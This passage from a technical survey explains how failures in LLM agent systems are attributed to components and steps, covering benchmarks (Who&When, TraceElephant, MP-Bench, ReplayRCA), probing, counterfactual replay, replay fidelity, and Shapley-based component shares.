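Three annotators each spent tens of hours producing the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of cases and initially disagreed on about 20%, then settled their differences by discussion.

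The benchmark came with three ways of asking a language model for the culprit:

- **All-at-once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the decisive error.
- **Binary search:** the model chooses the half of the log that contains the error, then splits that half again until one step is left.

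Binary search shortens the text quickly, but it can't recover from choosing the wrong half. The step-by-step method requires the model to judge early steps before it has seen their consequences.

In 2025, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the agent is easier because the same agent usually acts several times. In the laptop trace, someone who blamed the first model call instead of the second would have the right component but the wrong step. That might be enough to decide which team should investigate, but not what to change.

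Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, is right for 12% of the long logs, while the benchmark's original methods reached at most 8.8%. For the short logs, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best such fixed rule, because a raw score may mostly reflect where in the logs the labels tend to fall.

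### Newer models

In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several more recent models on part of Who&When. The scores for naming the right step were much higher than in 2025:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
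| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 14.2%, which came from the full benchmark. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If those are the sizes, the best score on long logs is 11 correct answers out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. Claude Opus 4.8 got one more long log right than Claude Opus 5.

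*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same month, used all 184 logs to test three other recent models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. It reports lower step accuracies, from 15% to 38%, with the three original methods. The models differ and the prompts may too, so it is hard to say how much each contributes to the gap.

Many of the wrong answers were only one step off. With the all-at-once method, the models in Deng and colleagues' study identified the exact step in 15% to 18% of logs, but came within one step of it in about 46%. Some of these near misses may be counting errors. Others may come from attributing the failure to an instruction when the annotators attributed it to the agent that carried it out, or the reverse. Ma and colleagues had earlier raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the long logs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a short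 reminder of the annotators' guidelines. So the prompts caused part of the poor performance in 2025.

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, has the model identify which steps used which earlier results before it decides what caused the failure. In one log, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent compared the table with a second ranking at step 16, and at step 19 the system reported that five films appeared in both, when the correct number was six. The table from step 12 contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so the mistake was in the comparison at step 16. An engineer can make the same check of inputs against outputs by hand.

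The method identified the right step in 49% to 53% of the logs, depending on the model. When Deng and colleagues removed the links between steps from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps, GLM-5.2's score fell from 53% to 40%, so the links themselves seem to help. However, GLM-5.2 scored only 17% on logs of 33 to 130 steps, so engineers still can't rely on such a method for long traces.

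### Do models contain the answer without giving it?

A model might give the wrong step because it can't tell where the failure is, or because it fails to turn what it has worked out into an answer. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with linear probes. While a model reads a log, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that looks for a pattern in them. For each step, it takes the activations *x* at the end of that step and calculates a score:

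*s = w · x + b*

The probe scored each step in a log using weights *w* and a constant *b*. These were trained on logs in which the step responsible for the failure was labelled, so that labelled steps got high scores and other steps got low ones. On new logs, the probe selected the step with the highest score as the one responsible.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. On the short logs, Qwen 7B, a small open model, identified the right step 14% of the time with the best prompt, while the probe found it 48% of the time. On the long logs, the scores were 7% and 29%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models hold information about the failing step that doesn't appear in their answers.

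They then used part of this information to change the models' answers. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to use, tended to focus on the failing step, while others had more influence on the number the model wrote. Passing the first group's choice to the second, which they call grafting, raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short logs to 30%. Grafting needs labelled logs to select the heads, but no label for the log under investigation.

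The probe had an advantage over the prompted models because only the probe had learned from labelled examples. It could have picked up the annotators' habits, including where in a log they tend to place the blame. Position alone is unlikely to explain a score of 48%, but it could explain some of the gap. The experiment also covered only models with up to 7 billion parameters. Larger models may have less hidden information to recover, since GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52% on the short logs when simply prompted for an answer, but they may also have more. Outsiders cannot check this for a commercial model, because probing requires access to the activations.

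### What missing inputs hide

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 184 cases and judged that in at least 21%, a developer could not reliably identify the component responsible from the outputs alone. An agent that leaves out an important fact may have overlooked it or never received it.

TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Captain-Agent and Magentic-One use teams of agents for research tasks, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that fixes software bugs. A program between the systems and their models recorded every request and reply. Each trace also includes metadata such as the agents' instructions, tools and overall design. Annotators independently labelled the component and step responsible for each failure. They agreed fairly well on the component and somewhat less on the step, and they settled doubtful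 cases together.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the traces and had a model that could search them name the culprit:

| Available information | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Without inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Without inputs or metadata | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The paper describes the difference in step accuracy between the first and last rows as a 76% improvement. This is a relative gain, from 0.17 to 0.30. With the full trace, the model named the right step in 13 more runs out of every 100, but it still named the wrong one in 70. Inputs made more difference than metadata, which supports recording the complete text that reaches each model call.

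In the laptop trace, the second model call's input contains the current policy. Without that input, the retriever would look like the only component at fault. The guard model's metadata also matters, because its instructions would show whether it was supposed to check dates.

Giving the model the right answer also raised its step accuracy on the full traces, from 26% to 30%. The position of the responsible step made a much larger difference in Magentic-One, where the model found 8% of those in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Early mistakes in that system were often bad plans, which may look sensible until something later fails. These experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may do better, but the comparison between full and partial traces will probably stay accurate for longer than the scores.

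### Injected failures

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute. *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor to Who&When, avoids them by creating its own failures. It starts from a successful run, replays the first part exactly, and inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark for training, the benchmark keeps a run only if the inserted error changes the outcome from success to failure. The label is known in advance because the run succeeded without that error.

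This made it possible to build a far larger collection of 12,326 failures, covering 15 agent frameworks and 18 kinds of error. Some of the tasks involve images or video. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had used a similar approach in *AgenTracer* to produce training data. Their model has only 8 billion parameters but did better on Who&When than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

Injected errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. Deng and colleagues gave the same three models 300 text logs from Who&When Pro. With the all-at-once method, the models identified the right step in 68% to 72% of the logs, about four times their scores on Who&When. DeFA reached 80% with GLM-5.2, but it identified the type of error correctly in only 41% of the logs.

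Log length probably explains some of the difference. When Deng and colleagues grouped the logs by length, the middle group had 6 to 8 steps in Who&When Pro and 11 to 32 in Who&When. An injected mistake may also stand out from the text around it, whereas an agent's own mistake usually follows from its earlier reasoning. The labels in Who&When may also be wrong more often. The comparison can't separate these causes, so a team that tests a diagnostic tool on injected failures should expect it to do worse on real ones.

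Injecting an error doesn't completely settle which component is responsible, either. Suppose someone inserted the expired policy into a successful run of the shop's assistant, and the model then followed it. The inserted error would be decisive under Who&When's definition, but the model would be responsible under TraceElephant's because it could still have detected the conflict.

### Uncertain labels

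Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of Who&When's cases, all from the GAIA benchmark, and considered the label uncertain in 14. They give three reasons, and some cases had more than one:

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The system made several separate attempts at the task | 9 |
| Responsibility was divided between agents | 5 |
| The labelled step contained no clear error | 7 |

One run shows the first two problems together. The system made four attempts to find a web page, first by scrolling, then with a calendar, and each went wrong differently. During the second attempt, the agent in charge told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated and did not report that the control was missing. An annotator who can assign only one label has to choose one of the four attempts and then one of the two agents.

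The uncertain labels also affected the scores. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels that Ma and colleagues considered certain and 7% of the others, while GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%. The better model may have disagreed with the labels more often where they were doubtful, but with only 14 such cases this is a guess. The review supports a method that Ma and colleagues themselves propose, which edits a suspected step and reruns the system instead of relying on labels.

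### More than one valid answer

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have several valid attributions. Two engineers can disagree about a step because they would have solved the task differently. If an agent starts writing code to answer a question, an engineer who expected a web search will see a mistake, while one who considers code a reasonable first try will look for the problem in a later step.

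MP-Bench, published in March 2026, is a set of 289 failed runs from the same kinds of systems as Who&When. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and explained what the agent should have done. This took about 346 hours in total, or 31 minutes per person for each long run and 14 for each short one. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one.

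Those figures probably exaggerate the disagreement over who is responsible. The experts could mark any number of steps, so a strict expert would mark many minor errors that the others ignored, even if they all agreed on which step mattered most. The results are better evidence that experts disagree about what counts as a mistake, which Who&When's definition assumes is already settled.

MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. In and colleagues asked each language model for three diagnoses per run, combined them into a similar ranking, and compared the two. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. That seems partly right, but a ranking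 is also easier to score well on, because a model gets credit for placing a relevant step near the top.

Combining models from different companies gave better rankings than asking one model three times. This suggests that the shop could cheaply ask two or three different models which step caused the failure, then start by reading the steps that more than one of them names. If one model names the retriever and another names the second model call, they may both be right, and the engineer should check whether correcting either step would have changed the answer.

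### Sharing the blame within one run

Responsibility can also be a matter of degree. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measure how much each step reduced the chance of success. They restart an agent many times from the state it had reached after a given step and count how often it succeeds. Let *Vₜ* be the chance of success after step *t*, and *V₀* the chance at the start. The share of blame for step *t* is:

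*share = (Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ) / V₀*

In a failed run, the chance of success ends at zero, so the shares add up to 1. A step that raises the chance of success gets a negative share.

Shen and colleagues used this to check the diagnoses of four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 47 failed runs of a coding agent. At 66% of the steps the models identified as the cause, the measured chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of their 162 answers were in the interval where it dropped the most. Across 57 runs, 10 of them successful, three models from different generations picked exactly the same step only 3 times. GPT-6 Astra reported a "first mistake" in 8 of the 10 successful runs, though such a mistake can't have been decisive.

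Some of the apparent misses could be noise. Direct tests of a blamed step often used 16 restarts on each side of it, which is too few to detect a small drop reliably. The study also included only tasks that the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, which were 21 of 150. Even so, the results suggest that a convincing explanation of a failure often points to a step that made little difference.

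Because the measure compares each step with how the system usually behaves, it assigns no blame to a component that fails in the same way every time. Suppose the small model detects the conflict between the policies in 40% of runs. The index returns the expired policy every time, so the chance of a right answer is 40% both before and after the search. It falls to zero only when the second model call writes its refusal. The measure therefore puts all the blame on that call, even though removing the expired policy from the index would raise the chance of a right answer to nearly 100%. To find the retriever's contribution, the shop would have to change the retriever and see how the answers change.

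## Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

If the retriever's mistake was decisive, the assistant would have said yes without it. We can't confirm this from the trace, because it records only the run in which the retriever returned the expired policy. Ma and colleagues therefore treat a diagnosis read from a log as a hypothesis and test it by replay, which means re-running a recorded request from a chosen step, with or without a change.

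Replaying a run can show that a reasonable reading of the log was wrong. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, had a model mark errors that did not seem decisive on their own. They then rewound failed runs to one of these errors, corrected it and let the agents continue. For MetaGPT, a team of agents answering exam questions, the failed runs then succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 1% when the agents continued from the same point without a correction. Many of these errors therefore mattered more than the log suggested. Some of the gain may have come from the model that wrote the corrections, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was probably stronger than the agents.

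### The procedure

1. Restore the system to its state just before the suspected step.
2. Change that step and nothing else.
3. Let the system continue by itself, and check the outcome.
4. Repeat this several times, because a model's replies vary.
5. Replay the run equally often from the same point without the change.

Researchers restore the state in several ways. Ma and colleagues save a checkpoint at every step and load the one they need. *VERSE* (2026), which tests repairs to coding agents' runs, starts each replay in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the task's files and programs) with the original version of the code. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues restart the whole system but intercept its calls to models and tools. Until the system reaches the suspected step, their program answers each call with the recorded result and stops if a call differs from the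 recorded one.

Checkpoint-based replay requires more than an ordinary message log. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When logs, so they ran the tasks again and saved checkpoints.

The effect of a change is the difference between two success rates:

*effect = p₁ − p₀*

Here *p₁* is the success rate with the change and *p₀* the rate without it. Suppose the shop's engineer restores the laptop request to the moment after the search, deletes the expired policy from the results and lets the model answer. In 20 replays, the assistant says yes 19 times. In 20 unchanged replays it says yes 8 times, because the small model sometimes notices that the policies conflict. The effect is 95% − 40%, or 55 percentage points. With *n* replays of each kind, an approximate 95% interval is:

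*effect ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )*

The estimated effect is 55 ± 24 points, so the true effect is probably between 31 and 79. The engineer can be confident that removing the policy helps, but not about how much it helps. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many replays.

With only five replays of each kind, five successes against two is weak evidence that the change made a difference. If it made none and seven of the ten replays succeeded, a gap this large in either direction would still occur one time in six.

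Changing only one thing is hard. Deleting the old policy, for example, also shortens the prompt and moves the current policy from third place to second. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) recommends controls that replace text with harmless text of the same length. The engineer could replace the old policy with an irrelevant passage of that length. If the answers improve as much as they did after the deletion, the old policy's content was the problem.

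The change also has to leave some work for the system to do. Replacing the second model call's reply with "yes" would succeed every time, as would replacing any wrong answer with the right one, so it reveals little about why the run failed. It is more informative to add the expiry dates to that call's input and see whether the model then picks the current policy.

### Why unchanged replays matter

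Some failed runs succeed on a second try without any repair. Huang and colleagues measured this for seven combinations of system and task, with 50 failed runs for each. Four of them show how much the rate varies:

| System and task | Success when unchanged | Success when corrected | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | 46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
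| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | 23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, school maths (GSMPlus) | 42.1% | 49.4% | 7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, research questions (GAIA) | 2.7% | 7.6% | 4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |

Most of MathChat's recoveries on school maths would probably have happened without the corrections. If the runs had not also been replayed unchanged, those corrections would have looked about as effective as the ones for MetaGPT.

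Replays can also lose a success. When Huang and colleagues replayed successful Magentic-One runs without changing anything, only 37% succeeded again.

Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed runs from three agent systems. They set the model's temperature to 0, which should make its replies as repeatable as possible. Restarting a task reproduced the failure 68% of the time, and replaying the recorded steps up to a chosen point raised this to 81%. The best of three methods that restarted the whole task repaired 6.9% of the failures in up to three attempts. Correcting a suspicious step and continuing from there repaired 20.2% in one attempt. Repairs that start in the middle of a run therefore seem more promising than restarting the task, though the two approaches also differ in what they change.

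### DoVer

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, automates the test in four stages:

1. A model divides the log into trials, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out.
2. For each trial, a model names a suspected step or agent and gives a reason.
3. A model turns the diagnosis into a change, either a new plan or a new instruction from the orchestrator (the agent in charge) to another agent.
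4. DoVer restores the checkpoint, makes the change and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

Dividing the log into trials lets DoVer test a separate diagnosis for each attempt in a run.

DoVer counts a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeed. Otherwise, it checks whether the agents followed the new instruction and how many milestones of a human solution they reached. The diagnosis is refuted if they followed the instruction in at least two replays but made little progress, and partly confirmed if they made clear progress. All other cases are inconclusive.

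| Failed tasks | Successful replays | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench | 17.6% | 15% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, GAIA | 17.6% | 16% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus | 49.0% | not measured | not measured | not measured |

DoVer repaired 18% to 28% of failed trials in the Magentic-One agent framework and confirmed or refuted roughly 30% to 60% of the diagnoses. It repaired 49% of failed trials in MathChat, a system built on a second framework, AG2.

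One refuted diagnosis, for a question about a train timetable, was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened that file. When DoVer told the agent to open it, the agent did so, and the run still failed.

In one inconclusive case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article. The agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page instead. Ma and colleagues later added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive. Inconclusive cases can therefore show which abilities the agents lack.

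DoVer's confirmations are weaker evidence than its refutations. In the laptop example, unchanged replays succeed 40% of the time, so a change with no effect would produce at least two successes in three replays 35% of the time. The reported success rates also include runs that would have recovered without help. This matters most for GSMPlus, where unchanged replays recovered 42% of the failures in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The runs and models differed, so subtracting that 42% from DoVer's 49% would not give DoVer's effect, but second tries may account for much of its success there.

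Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that prompt for a revision at the end of the run. Neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When. Because both methods continued from the end of the log, the comparison doesn't show how often the agents would have recovered if rerun from the step that DoVer changed.

### Resampling a step

DoVer depends on a good correction, because a poor one can make a correct diagnosis look wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids this problem by resampling a decision from the same model with the same input. If the run then often succeeds, the outcome depended on what happened from that step onwards. The software can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the text in the agent's context, or switch to another model.

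Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it. Suppose an agent's only mistake is at step 6. If the engineer resamples step 2, the agent also repeats its decision at step 6 and may get it right, which makes step 2 look responsible. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which the confidence interval for resampling's effect excludes zero. Like TraceElephant's definition of responsibility, this rule tends to select the last chance to avoid the failure.

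For the laptop question, that step is the second model call. Resampling, like Shen and colleagues' measure, can't implicate the retriever, because the retriever returns the same passages every time. To test the retriever, the engineer would have to replace its result, which is another of Shah's operations.

Failures that require two mistakes need a different calculation. Shah uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It averages how much each step adds, over every order in which the steps could be added. In one test, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled:

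| Recorded mistakes kept | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| One | 30% |
| Neither | 9% |

Keeping either step's mistake raises the chance of failure by 21 percentage points if the other step is free to vary, and by 70 points if the other step's mistake is also kept. The average is 45.5 points, so each step accounts for half of the total 91-point increase. Causal Agent Replay estimated 44 and 45 points for these two steps, and almost nothing for a third step that had no influence.

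Shah validated the method only on small synthetic models whose causes were known in advance, and the demonstrations use simulated tools. The results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would diagnose failures of real agents.

In AgenTracer, Zhang and colleagues replace an agent's action with guidance from an oracle, a source that supplies a correct action, rather than resampling it. They look for the step where this replacement makes the run succeed. Using an oracle reduces the risk that a bad correction will hide a real mistake, but it also gives the agent information it may not have had.

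### One success in three

In Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, a single successful correction is enough to make a step responsible. A model proposes three small corrections to each step except the last, and the step's responsibility score is:

*score = 1 if at least one corrected run succeeds, and 0 otherwise*

On four benchmarks, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The rate ranged from 22% on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult web-search questions, to 52% on school arithmetic.

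The score doesn't subtract successes that would have occurred without the correction. If continuations were as variable as in the laptop example, a correction with no effect would have a 78% chance of at least one success in three tries. *VERSE* is stricter and counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. This would reduce the chance of a lucky pass from 40% for one replay to 16%.

CausalFlow also doesn't always run the corrected version. When it has no program to execute the remaining steps, a language model predicts the outcome instead. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two browsing benchmarks and found 91% valid on one and 86% on the other.

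A larger concern is that the model writing the corrections had access to the right answer, although it was instructed not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered performance by 21 points on SealQA Hard, where the repair rate in the main test was only 21.9%. The model may therefore have produced some of these corrections by working backwards from the answer instead of finding the mistake. In *VERSE*, by contrast, the model that proposes repairs is given the failing tests but not the reference solution.

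### ReplayRCA

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark set in a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock records. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. The simulator restores the state before that step by repeating the recorded actions, and checks that each result matches the original exactly. It then makes the change, and the original agent continues five times. For comparison, five other continuations repeat the agent's original action at the same step. The score is the success rate with the replacement action minus the success rate with the original action.

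The replacement is a single tool call, and the benchmark removes or shortens any free text in the call so that a model can't raise its score by sending the agent a new plan. A program checks the final records, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

Canale and Soulis selected 62 persistent failures. A failure counted as persistent if the agent failed at least two of three new attempts at the task, and if repeating its original action at the first irreversible step led to success no more than one time in five. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

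Even among these persistent failures, repeating the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the step, as one run of 44 steps shows. The agent had sent an incomplete email to a customer about a late delivery:

| Replacement | Success with change | Success without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
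| Check an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Different refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

Unchanged replays from steps 42 and 43 had quite different results, even though the steps are adjacent. Comparing a changed replay from one step with an unchanged replay from another could therefore be misleading.

Models that agreed with the others about where a run went wrong did not always repair it well. In 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models named most often. That was the highest rate of any model, but GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth for repairs. The benchmark gives no credit for choosing the correct step if the replacement action is poor. It covers only one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures, so the benchmark's ranking may not apply elsewhere.

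### What makes a replay differ from the original

A replay is a fair test only if everything apart from the change is as it was in the original run. Several things can get in the way:

| Source of difference | Example from the shop | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices by the model | It notices the conflict in some replays | More replays |
| The vendor's computers | The same request and seed give another reply | More replays, or a model on the shop's own server |
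| Outside information | Someone has rebuilt the document index | Recorded search results |
| Side effects of tools | The agent issues a second refund | A separate copy of the payment system |
| Hidden state of a program | A saved login has expired | Restoring more of the program's state |

Even at temperature 0, a hosted model can give different replies to the same request. Shah attributes this partly to rounding. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order may depend on how many other requests the vendor handles at the same time. A tiny difference can change one word, which can then change the words after it.

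Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs are too few to estimate a general rate, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

Using recorded results in a replay keeps updates to websites and databases from affecting the steps before the change being tested. After that change, the agent may request a page it never opened in the original run, so only the live page is available, and it may be different by then.

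A replay could send money or delete files again, so tools with real side effects need a test copy. Shah leaves such tools out of scope. The engineer also has to restore the state from before any refund, since deleting a message doesn't undo the refund.

Hidden state is harder to notice. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of phone apps. They executed the recorded code without a model, which removed the model's randomness. With the stated settings, 42 replays matched the original run's printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched.

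Most mismatches were in printed text, such as login expiry times. When the comparison ignored that text, the numbers were 66 and 70. Differences in printed text are harmless when a program repeats recorded code, but a live agent reads the text and might act on it.

Some differences remained even when every check passed. In one run with 20 logins, one version of the replay received the same login token every time and the other received 20 different tokens. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to add a playlist with the first. This worked in the replay with different tokens but failed in the other, because logging out had cancelled its only token.

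### Identical snapshots, different runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main experiment, published in November 2026, shows how a common check can miss hidden state. They took 24 states from a simulated tool environment where calls sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model was involved. They saved a snapshot of each state, restored it five times and confirmed that the copies were identical byte for byte.

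The five copies then behaved identically in all 24 cases. But when 5% of tool calls failed at random, the copies differed from the original run in 9 cases, and when 20% failed, they differed in 20 cases.

The snapshots left out the random-number generator's position in the fixed sequence of numbers it produces from a seed. If the original run had already used ten numbers, it continued with the eleventh, but each copy started again with the first. The copies therefore matched one another but not the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the generator's position, every copy matched the original. Repeating the recorded actions from the beginning with the same seed also worked, because this moved the generator to the right position.

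The final grade was the same in every case because the program repeated failed calls until they succeeded. The experiment therefore doesn't show that this kind of mismatch changes the results of real diagnoses. A language model might react to an unexpected error by choosing another tool, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

### The replay certificate

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes a failure to something in a run should report a replay certificate. This is the measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate reference run, with nothing changed in either. Comparing restored runs only with one another isn't enough. The researcher should set the required rate before the test.

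How closely a restored run must match the original depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about what would have happened in this exact run, the restored run must follow the same steps as the original. For a claim about success rates, restored and original runs only need to succeed about equally often. Matching success rates may be the only practical option with a hosted model.

For the laptop question, the shop could send the original request many times, restore the saved state equally often and compare how often each method gives a correct answer. If both rates are really 40%, the shop would need about 400 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 10 points. That is far too many for a single complaint, but the shop could test its replay system once and reuse the result for similar requests.

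The certificate is a proposal, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp do not yet apply the full standard themselves. They found no measured certificate in the earlier methods they reviewed, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay. ReplayRCA comes close because it checks every recorded result exactly, but it depends on a simulator that always responds in the same way.

### Cost

Testing every step requires many replays. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, give the total as the number of steps times the number of changes per step times the number of repeats. ReplayRCA's failed runs average 66 steps. Testing three changes at each step, five times each, would take 990 continuations, plus 330 unchanged ones for comparison. Continuations from later steps take less computation because less of the run remains.

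Cha and colleagues trained a small model to predict which events would have the largest effects before anyone replays them. It uses features such as an event's place in the flow of messages and whether the event involved a tool or memory. On kinds of traces it had not seen in training, its top five choices included 93% of the events it was meant to find, compared with 73% for an earlier version. Training still requires replays, and the model predicts the effect of removing an event, which can differ from the effect of correcting it. The shop's trace has only eight spans, so an engineer could skip the model and test the two errors found by reading the trace.

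### A repair may not reveal the cause

A successful replay shows that changing one step can fix the run, but the failure may have started at a different step. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could fix the run.

Broad repairs are especially uninformative about what caused a failure. On a set of programming tasks, asking the model to revise its whole solution fixed 80% of failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow's smaller corrections. But the full revisions often changed so much that they gave little indication of which step had gone wrong.

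A replay that still fails after a step is corrected doesn't prove that the step was harmless. The correction may have been poor, or the run may have contained a second error that would have caused the failure by itself.

Replay also can't test causes that came before the recorded request. It can show that the expired policy led to the wrong answer, but not why the policy was still in the index, because the program that builds the index has no span in the trace.

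## Measuring each component's share by replacing it across many requests

Replaying the laptop request tests the cause of one wrong answer, but it can't show whether the retriever limits the shop's assistant more than any other component does, because other customers get wrong answers for other reasons. To compare components, the shop can replace one with a better version, keep the rest of the system the same, and measure how often the assistant succeeds on a fixed set of requests. It then puts the original back and repeats the test with the next component, using the same requests.

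The replacement can be a real product, such as a larger model, or an ideal component that exists only in the test. To simulate ideal retrieval, people find the documents each question requires, and the test program gives the model exactly those. A real replacement shows what the shop would gain by switching to it, and an ideal one gives a rough limit on how much any improvement to that component could help. Unlike resampling a single run, this method can reveal that a component is at fault even if it fails the same way every time.

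### An example with two components

Suppose the shop collects 500 of its hardest questions, writes down the right answers, and runs the assistant in four versions:

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval as built | 70% | 84% |
| Ideal retrieval | 88% | 92% |

Ideal retrieval alone gains 18 points and the larger model alone gains 14. If these gains added up, the two together would bring success to an impossible 102%. They actually gain 22 points. The difference is an interaction effect, which means that the value of one replacement depends on whether the other is in place:

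*interaction = 92 − 88 − 84 + 70 = −10 points*

The interaction is negative because the replacements repair some of the same failures. The laptop question is probably one of them, since ideal retrieval would leave out the expired policy and a larger model might notice that the two policies conflict. If no question needs both repairs, and neither replacement spoils a right answer, the failures divide as follows:

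| What repairs the failure | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Either replacement | 10% |
| Only ideal retrieval | 8% |
| Only the larger model | 4% |
| Neither | 8% |

The four success rates can't confirm this division. They would be the same if 2% of questions needed both repairs and another 12% could be fixed by either repair alone. The shop has to compare the four results question by question to find out.

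With 100 questions, the estimate of the interaction would be uncertain by about 6 points either way, and with 500 by about 3, even if each version always gave the same answer to the same question. Random variation in the model's replies would add to this uncertainty.

### Shapley shares

How much of the 22-point gain belongs to retrieval depends on which component the shop replaces first:

| Order of replacement | Gain from retrieval | Gain from the model |
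|---|---|---|
| Retrieval first | 18 | 4 |
| Model first | 8 | 14 |
| Average | 13 | 9 |

The averages are Shapley values, which always add up to the joint gain. Shah applies the same rule to the steps of a single run.

Retrieval's share of 13 points doesn't predict the result of any particular change. If the shop has already switched to the larger model, ideal retrieval will add only 8 points. The shares also don't show the overlap. In a system where ideal retrieval alone reached 83% and the larger model alone reached 79%, the shares would still be 13 and 9, but there would be no interaction. The shares also leave out cost, and the shop can buy a larger model today but not ideal retrieval. The four success rates are more useful than the two shares for deciding what to buy.

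Calculating the interaction between two components, each with two possible models, requires results for all four combinations. *PRISM* (2026) swaps the models behind the memory and planning modules of an agent in a simulated physical environment. The agent succeeded 74% of the time with GPT-5.2 in both modules, 72% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for planning, and 70% with Claude only for memory. There is no result with Claude in both, so a reader can't calculate the interaction.

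### Retrievers and models in research agents

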